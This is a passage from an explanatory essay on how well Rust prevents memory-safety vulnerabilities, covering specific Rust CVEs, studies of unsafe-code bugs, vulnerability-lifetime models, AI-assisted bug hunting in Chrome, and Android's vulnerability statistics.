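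Scudo is the kind of mitigation that software makers developed for C and C++. It also made this bug easier to notice, because it caused a crash instead of silent corruption. The crash reports didn't show that an overflow was responsible, though, which slowed the diagnosis. Phone makers don't have to use Scudo, which is one reason Google still issues CVEs for bugs that Scudo would stop.

The first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel followed in December 2025. It concerns Binder, the driver that carries messages between parts of Android, which developers had rewritten in Rust. The bug involves a doubly linked list, which the borrowing rules make awkward to write. To remove an item, a program has to change the pointers of both its neighbors, and this goes wrong if another thread is changing the same pointers. The compiler could not check that no other thread was doing so, so the programmer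 used an unsafe block and justified it in a comment, which OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) reproduces. The programmer reasoned that an item is never on any list except its owner's, so it must be either on this list or on none.

Debian's *CVE-2025-68260* explains that both of those cases are safe, but a third was possible. The routine that shuts down a node took the lock that protects the list, moved the items to a temporary list, and released the lock before going through them. Meanwhile, another thread could try to remove one of these items from the original list, and the two threads would then change the same pointers at once. The comment's reasoning was sensible but relied on a false premise, and no tool had checked it against the rest of the driver.

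People disagree about how serious this bug was. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* says that attackers could not use it to steal data or run code. OSV lists a severity of 7.8 out of 10, with a high potential impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the UAE Cyber Security Council warns of memory corruption. Users would probably see a crash, but the worst case could be more serious because corrupted list pointers are a common starting point for exploits in C. The kernel's maintainers announced the bug together with more than 150 vulnerabilities in C code. These counts don't show which language is safer, because the kernel contains far more C than Rust.

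*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third case, a memory error that an AI model made by Anthropic found in a virtual machine monitor. This kind of program lets several customers' operating systems share one physical computer without reaching each other's data. Its developers had written it in a memory-safe language, but the bug was in an unsafe operation and let a guest system write out of bounds into the host's memory. Virtual machine monitors can't avoid unsafe operations, because they have to give the hardware real memory addresses.

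A malicious customer could easily have used the bug to crash the host, which is serious when other customers' systems run on it. Taking control of the host is harder, and the model could not write a working exploit, though it had written many for other programs. The bug had no fix when Anthropic published its report in April 2026, so the company withheld the product's name and the details, and outsiders could not yet check the claim.

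The fourth case is the one we know least about. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), which announced Chrome 153 in September, lists CVE-2026-87528 as "Type confusion in Rust". Type confusion means that a program treats a value of one type as another, such as a number as an address. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-87528*, the flaw might have let a web page run code outside Chrome's sandbox on Windows. Averlon lists its severity as 9.6 out of 10, while Google rated it medium. Google's entry gives no cause, and Google routinely restricts the details of a bug until most users have the fix. The mistake could be in unsafe Rust, in the code that connects Rust to C++, or in the compiler. Until Google publishes more, the entry is evidence only that something went wrong around Chrome's Rust code.

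### What the systematic studies found

Finding out which mistakes are typical requires looking at many bugs. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?*, collected 186 memory-safety bugs in Rust software, including every one with a CVE up to the end of 2020. The bugs came from Rust's security advisory database, a list of fuzzing results, the Rust project's bug tracker, and five other popular projects. The team read the reports and fixes by hand to find the cause of each bug.

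Of the 186 bugs, 185 needed unsafe code, either in the program itself or in a library it used. The exception was a bug in the compiler.

| Cause | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Automatic release of memory that unsafe code was still using or had not properly set up | 35 |
| Functions with a wrong declaration, or mishandled calls to code in another language | 29 |
| Generic types and traits that accept more than they can safely handle | 52 |
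| Ordinary mistakes such as a missing length check, combined with unsafe code | 69 |

In the first row, the automatic release of memory, which normally protects the programmer, causes the bug. Suppose a routine creates a piece of text, uses an unsafe function to build a vector that uses the same memory, and returns the vector. The compiler treats the text and the vector as separate values, so it adds its usual instruction to release the text at the end of the routine. The returned vector then points to released memory, which the program releases again when the vector's scope ends. The usual fix is to add a call that prevents the automatic release of the text.

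A typical bug in the third row involves the thread label `Send`. A library author writes a container and adds the label by hand, but forgets to require that its contents are also `Send`. Another programmer can then put an `Rc` into the container and share it between threads, which can corrupt the count of owners. That programmer has written no unsafe code and gets no error from the compiler.

Xu and colleagues considered many of these bugs mild. All the CVEs were in libraries, and the team found no clear case of one causing a memory error in another program. Often the library only made an error possible, and the person who reported it had to write a complicated program to prove it. This would rarely count as a vulnerability in a C library, because C programmers expect the caller to use the library as documented. Comparing CVE counts for Rust and C libraries therefore makes Rust look worse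 than it is.

The number of known bugs depends on how hard people look. Bae and colleagues wrote a program called Rudra that searches Rust code for three patterns of mistake, without running the code. In July 2020 they downloaded all 43,000 packages in Rust's public registry. About 33,000 were suitable for analysis, and the scan took six and a half hours. The results led them to 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs in 145 packages. By September 2021 these made up just over half of the memory-safety bugs recorded in Rust's advisory database since 2016.

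One of Rudra's patterns concerns panics, which are supposed to be the safe way for a Rust program to stop. The standard library routine `retain` deletes unwanted characters from a piece of text. It uses a function supplied by the caller to decide whether to keep each character, and moves the ones it keeps toward the front. If that function panics halfway through, the text is left half edited and may no longer be valid. Some programs catch the panic and carry on, which is dangerous if other unsafe code relies on the text being valid. The fix is to set the text's length to zero before starting and to set the new length at the end, so that a panic leaves the text empty.

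Experts wrote and reviewed much of this code. Two of the bugs Rudra found were in the standard library and one was in the compiler, and on average the bugs had existed for over three years. Bae and colleagues ran the fuzzing programs that came with six packages for 24 hours each, but found none of the bugs that Rudra had found in those packages. Many of these bugs appear only when a routine handles an unusual type of data, and a fuzzer varies the data but not the type.

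About half of Rudra's reports were real bugs at its strictest setting, and only 16% to 26% at its loosest, depending on the pattern. The team had to check 2,390 reports by hand, although at 150 an hour this is only about 16 hours of work. Rudra also misses any bug that fits none of its patterns, so although the 145 packages are less than half a percent of those it analyzed, the true share is certainly higher. Other tools have since found more bugs, including 16 memory-safety issues that *MirChecker* found in a dozen packages. In *CULPA*, Chen, Lu and colleagues criticize earlier tools for looking for particular patterns instead of the underlying cause, and propose a more general detector.

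Both studies support the view that Rust confines memory errors to a small part of the code, but they don't show that programmers write that part well.

### Holes in the compiler

The remaining bug in Xu's collection let programmers break the memory rules without unsafe code. The compiler accepted code that extended a borrowed value's lifetime to the program's entire run, so the program could keep using the value after it was released.

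There have been other holes of this kind. Xu and colleagues counted over 200 reports of unsoundness in the Rust project by the end of 2020, most of them assigned to the compiler team. The number of new reports per quarter stayed fairly steady, which they attribute to the steady addition of new features. They also note that some holes come from the design of the language and are hard to close.

Most users face less danger than they might expect from the number of holes, because a programmer is unlikely to write by accident the strange code that many of them require. The holes matter more to anyone who relies on the compiler to make untrusted code safe, since an attacker can write such code on purpose. Rust's checks protect well against mistakes, but they were a poor substitute for a sandbox in 2020, and there is no reason to think they have become a good one.

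### Failures that have nothing to do with memory

Many security problems would remain even with a perfect compiler and flawless unsafe code. A shop's website may show an invoice to anyone who types its number into the address bar, because the programmer forgot to check who is asking. An attacker may log in with a stolen password. In both cases the program accesses only its own memory and runs as written.

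Rust still allows some bugs that resemble the ones it prevents. *Rust in the Linux ecosystem* (Ojeda, 2021) distinguishes data races, which Rust rules out, from race conditions in general, which it doesn't. Suppose two people withdraw $80 at the same moment from an account with $100 in it. Each request locks the balance, reads $100, and unlocks it. Each then locks the balance again and subtracts $80. The requests never access the balance at the same time, so there is no data race, but the bank has paid out $160. Safe Rust also allows memory leaks, in which a program keeps memory it no longer needs.

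The fixes in Chrome 153 give an idea of how common the other kinds are. Google rated 46 of the bugs critical or high in severity. Going by their short descriptions, about 35 were memory errors, including all five critical ones. Seven were missing or incorrect permission checks, three were race conditions and one was an injection flaw, in which the program treats data as instructions. Most of the medium-severity bugs were faulty permission checks, information leaks or misleading displays. One release of one browser is a small sample, but it fits the usual argument for dealing with memory errors first. It also suggests that a Chrome written entirely in safe Rust would still need regular security updates.

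A crash can also do serious harm without any attacker. On November 18, 2025, many websites became unreachable because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries their traffic. According to Cloudflare (2025), the trouble started when it changed a database's permissions, which caused a query to return duplicate entries. These went into a file that Cloudflare's software uses to tell human visitors from bots. The file doubled in size, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network.

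The code that reads this file reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features, the characteristics it uses to judge a visitor. Normal use was about 60, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. The new file exceeded the limit, so the routine that loads it returned an error. The code that received the result called `unwrap`, a Rust function that extracts the value from a successful result and panics on an error. Visitors then got an error page. The network had mostly recovered by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the failures began, and Stas in Ops' *Cloudflare Incident* (2025) puts full recovery at 17:06.

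In a narrow sense, Rust worked as intended. A careless C program might have written the extra features past the end of the reserved memory, with unpredictable results. Stopping was better, but the program could have kept the previous file instead. The compiler requires programmers to handle a possible error before using the result, and `unwrap` counts as handling it. Whether stopping is acceptable depends on what relies on the program, which the compiler cannot determine.

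### Have attackers moved to other bugs?

If memory errors become rare, attackers might switch to other flaws, and users would gain less than the vulnerability counts suggest. Miller observed a similar shift as Microsoft's mitigations made exploits more expensive, with many attackers turning to tactics such as phishing.

The recent evidence is thin, and it mostly shows attackers exploiting memory errors in code that still has them. Chrome 153 fixed an out-of-bounds write in V8, the component that runs scripts on web pages. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, and SecurityWeek's *Chrome 153 Patches Seventh Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) counts it as the seventh such flaw in Chrome that year. Days earlier, Google had fixed another exploited flaw in V8, which CyberInsider describes as a type confusion.

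These two cases are weak evidence of what attackers do when a product has few memory errors left, because Chrome still contains a great deal of C++. V8 is also unusual because it translates scripts into machine code while the browser is running, and a mistake in that translation can produce machine code that accesses the wrong memory. Rewriting V8 in Rust would not rule this out, since Rust's compiler would check V8's own code but not the machine code that V8 produces.

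Attackers seem likely to shift somewhat to other kinds of flaws when a product moves to a memory-safe language, because they look for the easiest way in. This would not cancel the benefit, because most other flaws give an attacker less control than a memory error can. To measure the shift, researchers would need to know the causes of the flaws that attackers exploited in one product over several years, before and after the move, and they could count only the attacks that someone detected.

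## Why changing only new code works, and what stays in the old

Most of the code in Android and Chrome is still C and C++. Rewriting all of it would be an enormous job, and in 2024 Google argued that it isn't necessary. If programmers write new code in memory-safe languages and leave the old code mostly alone, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities should still fall steeply. The argument depends on the claim that the longer code has been in use, the fewer vulnerabilities it has left.

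### The arithmetic of vulnerability lifetimes

Suppose people find and fix the same fraction of the remaining vulnerabilities every year, whatever their age. Vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per million lines, then shrinks the way a radioactive substance decays:

D(t) = D₀ × e^(−t/T)

D₀ is the density when the code is new, t is the code's age in years, and e is about 2.718. T is the mean vulnerability lifetime, the average time from when a vulnerability enters the code to when it is fixed.

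Over five years of use, vulnerability density falls by a factor of e^(5/2.5), or 7.4, if T is 2.5 years, and by a factor of e^(5/4.1), or 3.4, if T is about 4.1 years. Google gives both factors, basing the larger on vulnerability lifetimes in Android and Chromium and the smaller on an academic study of open-source software. On these figures, translating a thousand lines of five-year-old C++ into Rust removes between a seventh and a third as many vulnerabilities as writing a thousand new lines in Rust prevents. Translation is also extra work, while the new lines have to be written anyway.

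Suppose programmers introduce 100 memory-safety vulnerabilities a year. The number in the code, N, changes each year by 100 − N/T, so it levels off at 100 × T, when people fix vulnerabilities as fast as others introduce them. That is 250 vulnerabilities if T is 2.5 years and 410 if T is 4.1 years. If all new code then moves to a memory-safe language, programmers stop introducing these vulnerabilities.

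| Years after the inflow stops | Left, T = 2.5 | Fixed that year | Left, T = 4.1 | Fixed that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 100 | 410 | 100 |
| 1 | 168 | 82 | 321 | 89 |
| 2 | 112 | 55 | 252 | 70 |
| 3 | 75 | 37 | 197 | 54 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 155 | 43 |
| 5 | 34 | 17 | 121 | 33 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 36 | 10 |

Nobody rewrites old code in this example. People keep finding and fixing bugs as before, but no new ones replace those they fix. If the rate of new vulnerabilities fell by half instead of to zero, the total would settle at half its old level.

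### Google's simulation

Large projects don't switch languages all at once, so Google simulated a gradual change. The simulated code base doubles in size every six years, and vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average. Developers switch to writing new code in memory-safe languages over ten years, following an S-shaped curve that is slow at first and fastest in the middle. Google chose numbers similar to those of Android and its other projects.

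The simulation ends with more memory-unsafe code than it started with but far fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities, because most of the vulnerabilities are in new code, and less unsafe code is added each year. Suppose a product has 10 million lines of C++, and its programmers add 1 million lines one year, half a million the next and a quarter of a million the year after. The total grows to 11.75 million lines, but the amount of new C++ halves each year.

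The simulation is a good explanation but not independent evidence, because its result follows from the decay that Google assumed. Android's actual numbers fell somewhat faster than in the simulation. Google suggests this may be because it was also making its C and C++ code safer.

The model is probably too hopeful because it treats old code as finished. Programmers keep editing old code, and their edits introduce bugs. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a large study of how vulnerabilities enter code, found that developers often contribute to them during maintenance, and that an average vulnerability results from at least four separate changes. A company that writes all its new features in Rust but maintains millions of lines of C++ therefore still introduces vulnerabilities, though fewer than before.

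### How long vulnerabilities last

The 3.4 figure is based on *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a 2022 academic study by Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues. They collected 5,914 CVEs from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL, and linked each CVE to the code change that fixed it.

A project's records show when someone fixed a vulnerability, but rarely when someone introduced it. The team wrote a program to estimate when that happened. It looks up when a programmer last changed each line that the fix removed, and each line next to those the fix added. It then averages the dates, giving more weight to changes that come up repeatedly. For instance, if the fix adds a missing length check, the neighboring lines probably date from when somebody forgot the check.

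The team tested the program on 1,171 CVEs whose origins researchers and maintainers had already traced. Individual estimates were often wrong by two years or more, but errors in opposite directions mostly canceled out, and the average was only 117 days too long. The team therefore calculated averages only for groups of at least 20 vulnerabilities.

The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years. It varied a great deal between projects:

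| Project | Mean lifetime in years |
|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 |
| Firefox | 3.7 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 |
| Tcpdump | 8.7 |

The exponential formula fitted well for lifetimes up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data. This matters for Google's argument because, under some other distributions, old vulnerabilities would disappear much more slowly than recent ones. The team also found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within the three biggest projects. Memory errors there last about as long as other flaws, so the model can use one value of T for all types.

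Less encouragingly, the average age of the vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days a year. The distribution of ages stayed exponential. Its shape should have changed if the average had risen because programmers were introducing fewer new bugs, leaving old ones to fix, as some kernel developers had hoped. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that programmers were introducing vulnerabilities at least about as fast as others fixed them, which fits the model's picture of a project that has not changed languages.

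### The bugs that nobody found

All these lifetimes come from vulnerabilities that someone eventually found. A bug that nobody has found hasn't been fixed, so its lifetime can't be measured yet.

This could make old code look much safer than it is. Suppose 100 vulnerabilities enter the code in the same year. Reviewers and fuzzers can find 60 of them, which have a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, and no existing method can find the other 40. After ten years, the exponential formula gives 2 vulnerabilities remaining, but there are actually 41. Data on fixed vulnerabilities can't reveal the error, because the recorded lifetimes fit the formula perfectly.

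Alexopoulos and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that people find few vulnerabilities in the oldest code because they don't look there. They doubted that the search differs drastically between old code and even older code. They may be right about where people look, but their answer doesn't address bugs that the available tools would miss in code of any age.

Growth also distorts the measurements. A project that doubles every six years has more young code than old, so it has more young bugs to find, which makes the average age of its fixed bugs lower than the true mean lifetime. If Google's 2.5 years is an average over the bugs fixed in some period, the true mean in such a project would be about 3.5 years, and five years of use would divide the density by about 4 instead of 7.4. That is still a large drop. The average vulnerability in the study was also younger than the average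 line of code around it, which is decent evidence that known vulnerabilities are concentrated in recent code.

The history of fuzzing gives a reason to take the hidden bugs seriously. Modern fuzzers came into wide use on open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected them to raise the average lifetime of memory errors for a while, by finding many very old ones, and then to lower it, by catching new ones early. They looked for this rise and fall in the Linux kernel but did not find it, and memory errors followed the same trend as other bugs.

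The kernel's USB code may show why. A researcher reported a batch of vulnerabilities there in 2017, found with a fuzzer, and another batch in 2019. Then a different team built a fuzzer that imitates USB devices, and it found more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively. Each new method reached bugs that the previous ones could not. (The study counts only CVEs, and many of the bugs that fuzzers find never get one, so the fuzzers may have helped more than the lifetimes suggest.)

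### AI search in Chrome

In 2026, AI models gave software makers another way to look for vulnerabilities. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a system that Chrome's security team built early that year, in which AI agents search the browser's source code. The agents can consult all of Chrome's earlier CVEs and its full code history, and a separate agent reviews their reports. The team scans the same code repeatedly because a model may find something on one pass that it missed on another. It also rescans the code when better models arrive.

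Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. One bug the system found early on had been in the code for over 13 years. An attacker who had already taken over the process that displays a web page could have used it to make the rest of the browser read files on the user's computer. From that description, the bug was probably a missing check rather than a memory error.

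A single 13-year-old bug is consistent with the model, but the total is harder to explain. With a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, about one vulnerability in 180 should last at least 13 years, and with a mean of 4.1 years, about one in 24.

In the model, people fix N/T vulnerabilities a year, so multiplying the yearly number of fixes by T gives N, the number in the code. The 23 versions before Chrome 149 had fewer than 1,072 fixes between them. At four weeks per version, that is at most about 600 a year, which for a T of 2.5 years implies that Chrome had at most about 1,500 security bugs to find. Google then fixed 1,072 in Chrome 149 and 150, and hundreds more in later versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Releases Patches for 370 Vulnerabilities in Chrome 151* (2026) reports 370 fixes in Chrome 151. ETV Bharat's *Google Releases Chrome 152 With Fixes For 327 Security Flaws* (2026) reports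 327 in Chrome 152, and its *Chrome 155 Update Fixes 247 Security Flaws, Including 4 Critical Bugs* (2026) reports 108 in Chrome 154 and 247 in Chrome 155. Chrome 156 followed in October with 353.

These seven versions include about 2,480 fixes, not counting Chrome 153. At the earlier rate, new code would have added only a few hundred bugs in that time. So Google seems to have already fixed more security bugs than the model implies existed.

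Part of the excess probably comes from a change in which bugs get reported. A human researcher hoping for a reward has little reason to spend a week on a minor bug, whereas an AI system can report every bug it notices. Most of the recent fixes are for less serious bugs. ASCII.jp's *Google Chromeに350件以上の脆弱性 最新版にアップデートを* gives the severity ratings for Chrome 156, and Infobae's *Google corrige 314 fallas de seguridad en Android y Chrome* (2026) gives them for a December update to Chrome 158.

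| Version | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome 151 | 7 | 71 | 170 | 122 | 370 |
| Chrome 155 | 4 | 53 | 122 | 68 | 247 |
| Chrome 156 | 6 | 61 | 197 | 89 | 353 |
| Chrome 158 update | 21 | 182 | 21 | 5 | 229 |

The December update breaks the pattern, with 203 of its 229 bugs rated high or critical. This is weak evidence against the pattern, because Google now assigns many of the ratings automatically and has rewritten its guidelines to make this easier, so a "high" rating in December may not mean the same as one two years earlier.

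Only the memory errors matter for the argument about programming languages. Google gave no breakdown for Chrome 149 and 150. Arghire (2026), in *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*, counts 163 memory corruption bugs and 125 use-after-free bugs in Chrome 156, together 82% of the fixes. Chromium's 2020 figure was around 70%, but it covered only high and critical bugs, so the share may not have risen. It has clearly not fallen sharply, which is unsurprising because the browser is still mostly C++.

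We don't know how old these memory errors are. Chrome's release notes give the date each bug was reported, but a bug reported in 2026 may have entered the code in 2025 or in 2010. According to Clubic's *Chrome : Google corrige cette fois plus de 350 failles de sécurité* (2026), most of the reports behind Chrome 156 date from 2026 and a few from as far back as 2018. The notes are also a poor guide to how much of the work AI did. Five entries mention help from Anthropic's Claude and four credit OpenAI's Codex Security, but the notes don't show how many of Google's own finds came from its AI system.

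### Android's November bulletin

The number of vulnerabilities in Android's monthly bulletin also jumped, from 25 in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) to 216 in November, 23 of them critical (Cybernews, 2026, *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk*). These two numbers are much weaker evidence than Chrome's.

The comparison depends heavily on which months it includes. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Android* (2025), Google has used most monthly updates since late summer 2025 only for the most urgent fixes. The October 2025 bulletin was empty and the November one had two entries. December's list was long, which Android Authority's *Updated Android Security Bulletin sets stage for a hefty December 2025* (2025) attributed to a probable switch to a quarterly cycle. November 2026 doesn't fit a strict quarterly pattern, but a quiet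 month before a heavy one is now normal. The last three bulletins of 2026, including December's with 85 vulnerabilities, average 109 a month.

Some of the code also comes from outside Google. Focus.ua's *ОС Android нужно обязательно обновить в ноябре* (2026) reports 119 November fixes in Android's own software and 97 in the Linux kernel and in components from chip makers such as Qualcomm and MediaTek. Chip makers also supplied about 50 of the more than 100 fixes in March 2026, according to figures in Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026). Chip makers choose their own programming languages and rate the severity of their own bugs.

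The usual breakdowns sort the vulnerabilities by what an attacker could gain, such as extra privileges, rather than by the underlying mistake, so they don't show how many are memory errors. The worst flaw in November was a memory error, a buffer overflow in the C++ code that makes preview images of videos and photos. Centrum.cz's *Google opravil v Androidu přes 200 bezpečnostních děr najednou* (2026) describes the fix, which checks the picture's dimensions and checks a number before converting it to a type that cannot be negative. Without such a check, a small negative number turns into an enormous positive one. The file has a copyright date of 2017, but someone may have introduced the flaw later.

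AI search may well have contributed to Android's total. The jump from 25 to 216 is no evidence of it.

### Is AI search emptying the old code?

A hopeful reading of Chrome's numbers is that AI search is using up a limited supply of old bugs. The model predicts a surge in fixes when search suddenly improves. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 250 vulnerabilities in the code and 100 new ones a year, AI search cuts the mean lifetime from 2.5 years to one. People then fix about 195 vulnerabilities in the first year, 135 in the second and 113 in the third. After that, the number fixed each year falls back toward 100, because programmers still introduce 100 a year. Better search eventually reduces the vulnerabilities in the code from 250 to 100, which is worthwhile, but they can't fall to zero unless programmers introduce fewer.

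AI can also reduce the number of new vulnerabilities by checking changes before they become part of the product. Google scans all changes to Chrome every 24 hours and says this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities in May 2026. This is still a search, so it misses any bugs the model doesn't detect.

The other reading is that old code was never as safe as the model implied. AI search would be finding bugs that earlier methods could not, as each new USB fuzzer did, and a better AI model next year would find more. My rough total for Chrome supports this reading, at least for the less serious bugs, and so does the lack of a clear decline in fixes after July. Chrome 156 had 353 fixes, only about two weeks after Chrome 155 had 247. But a few months is a short time, and we would also expect many fixes in the first year under the hopeful reading.

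The best way to decide would be to check the ages of the bugs that AI search finds. If the model is right and AI search finds old and new bugs equally well, those ages should follow the same exponential curve. With a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, about 14% of the bugs should be more than five years old and 2% more than ten. With a mean of 4.1 years, the shares are 30% and 9%. If the actual shares are much higher, people had been missing the old bugs. Google is well placed to check, because its automated system adds the date the bug entered the code to each report.

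Either way, the case for writing new code in a memory-safe language holds, because it depends on how many new bugs enter the code. The case for leaving old code alone is weaker, because attackers can use AI to search for bugs too. Fixes also reach some users late or never. According to Cybernews, 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive them, so a bug that Google finds and publishes may never be fixed on those devices. Google now plans to replace some of Chrome's old code with Rust and to harden the remaining C++. It is choosing parts with a long record of bugs, such as image decoders and font software, which is sensible on both readings.

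### Translating old code with AI

The age of code matters less in deciding whether to rewrite it if translation becomes easy. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a program called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) that aims to automate the work and produce the kind of Rust a skilled programmer would write. In July 2026, Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, was ported from Zig to Rust using AI. Zig, like C, leaves releasing memory to the programmer.

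How much safety is gained by translating C to Rust depends first on how much of the result is unsafe Rust. A line-by-line translator can only turn a C pointer into a raw pointer inside an unsafe block, which keeps the original memory errors. To produce safe Rust, the translator has to infer each memory block's owner, length and lifetime from the rest of the program, and it may have to redesign data structures such as doubly linked lists. An AI model can predict an owner or a lifetime, and the borrow checker will reject many of the wrong predictions. This makes Rust a better target for AI translation than a language whose compiler checks less.

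The compiler can't check whether the new program still does the same job as the old one. Developers can run the old tests on the new code, but tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, and old programs often have behavior that nobody wrote down. A developer translating the code may drop a permission check that looked redundant, and the new program will still compile.

The lifetime model suggests a drawback to translating old code into safe Rust. Flaws of all types seem to last about equally long, so ten-year-old code has lost most of its logic mistakes and memory errors of known kinds. The translation removes the remaining memory errors, but people have had no time to find any logic mistakes the translator introduces. Translation is probably worthwhile for an image decoder with a long record of buffer overflows. For C code that has needed no security fix in years, it depends on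 whether the code is really free of bugs or whether nobody has yet had the means to find them.

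## Android's vulnerability counts, 2019 to 2025

Android is the best-known test of the argument for using memory-safe languages only in new code. Google began to prioritize them for new Android code around 2019 and has reported the results in several blog posts, each giving only some of the numbers.

### The published figures

| Year | Memory-safety share of vulnerabilities | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Language of new code |
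|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 | Google starts to prioritize memory-safe languages |
| 2020 | no figure | fewer than in 2019 | Net new C++ far ahead of Rust |
| 2021 | no figure | fewer than in 2020 | Net new C++ far ahead of Rust |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 | Most new code in Android 13 is memory-safe; Rust is 21% of new C, C++ and Rust |
| 2023 | between 24% and 36% | slightly more than in 2022 | Net new C++ begins to fall, Rust grows |
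| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September | Net new Rust and C++ about equal |
| 2025 | below 20% | no figure | Net new Rust slightly ahead of C++ (first three quarters) |

The counts for 2019 and 2022 come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). The shares for 2019 and 2024 come from a September 2024 Google post, and Vander Stoep gave the 2025 share in November 2025. Google charted the 2020 and 2021 counts but did not state the numbers in its text. Malwarebytes' *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities* (2022) describes a decline every year from 2019 to 2022. The figure of 36 for 2024 is a projection from 27 vulnerabilities in nine months, at the same monthly rate.

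The last column mixes three measures. The statement about most new code in Android 13 includes Java and Kotlin. The 21% figure excludes them and compares Rust only with C and C++, the main alternatives to it at the lower levels of the system. The "net new" entries subtract deleted lines from added ones and cover only code that Google's developers wrote. A programmer who replaces 100 lines of C++ with 100 different lines adds nothing to the net figure, although the new lines can contain new bugs. Android's programmers may therefore still be writing more C++ than the last two rows suggest.

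Google counts vulnerabilities that appear in Android's security bulletins, which it describes as flaws of critical or high severity that outside researchers reported through its reward program, together with flaws reported internally. The count leaves out most less serious flaws and, presumably, most bugs that developers fixed before release. The data behind the 2025 share cover the Android platform's C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust code, including open-source code from other projects. That description leaves out the closed-source software that chip makers supply, which makes up much of many bulletins. SecurityWeek (2025) reported roughly 270 fixes for Android and its third-party components in the first half of 2025, or 45 a month. Google's own total was about 20 a month between 2019 and 2022.

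Vander Stoep published the 2025 share before the year's last full bulletin. He expected little change because Android has a 90-day patch window, so by November Google presumably knew about most of the vulnerabilities it would publish by the end of the year. Android Enterprise's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025) confirms that full bulletins are now quarterly, which shouldn't affect a yearly total much.

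Google does not seem to have published a share for 2026. In April, BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figure as the latest. If AI search turns up many old memory errors in C++, the 2026 share could rise even though new code has become safer.

### Why the share and the count can move apart

The memory-safety share of vulnerabilities can fall because memory errors become rarer or because people report more flaws of other kinds. In 2023 the share fell even though the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities rose slightly. Google explains in a footnote that people reported unusually many vulnerabilities that year, in line with what it expected from the growth of the code. If the memory-safety count rose from 85 to 90, for example, the total would have had to exceed 250 for the share to drop below 36%.

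The exact count for 2023 is uncertain. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) describes the projected 36 as roughly half of the previous year's number. That would put 2023 at about 72, which is not an increase from the 85 for 2022. Either the magazine rounded generously or Google had since revised its 2022 figure.

For the three years with both a share and a count, simple division gives the number of other vulnerabilities.

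| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities | 223 | 85 | 36 |
| Other vulnerabilities | about 70 | about 151 | about 114 |
| Total | about 293 | about 236 | about 150 |

Vulnerabilities unrelated to memory safety roughly doubled from 70 between 2019 and 2022. Had they stayed at 70, memory-safety bugs would have made up 55% of the total in 2022 instead of 36%. Nearly half of the drop in their share therefore came from the increase in other flaws. The number of memory-safety bugs is a better measure of progress than their share, and it fell 62% from 2019 to 2022 and 84% from 2019 to 2024.

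Neither number accounts for severity. In 2022 memory-safety vulnerabilities made up 36% of the total but 86% of those rated critical, the highest rating, and 89% of those that an attacker could exploit remotely. They also accounted for 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that Google had confirmed attackers were using over the preceding few years. Part of the reason is that Android offers most of its services to apps through Java code. Flaws there are usually logic mistakes, such as a missing permission check, and an attacker generally needs an app already on the phone to exploit them. The 36% therefore greatly understated memory errors' share of the danger, and the figure below 20% may do the same.

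### One bug in five million lines

Vander Stoep also compares the languages by their density of memory-safety vulnerabilities. The CrabbyAVIF overflow is the only one found in about 5 million lines of Rust, a density of 0.2 per million lines. Android's older C and C++ has about 1,000 per million lines, so he concludes that Rust's density is more than 1,000 times lower.

A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing any number of rare, independent events when the expected number is known. At the usual 95% level, a single event is compatible with an expected number between 0.025 and 5.6. (If the expected number were 0.025, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one event. If it were 5.6, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at most one.) Dividing by 5 million lines gives about 0.005 to 1.1 events per million lines. Even at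 the top of that range, Rust's density would be about 900 times lower than 1,000 per million.

A month after Vander Stoep's post, the Linux kernel's developers announced the bug in the Rust version of Binder. His 5 million lines may not include the kernel. If they do, there are two bugs to count, and the range becomes roughly 0.05 to 1.4. So the C and C++ figure and the differences between the two bodies of code are bigger problems for the comparison than chance.

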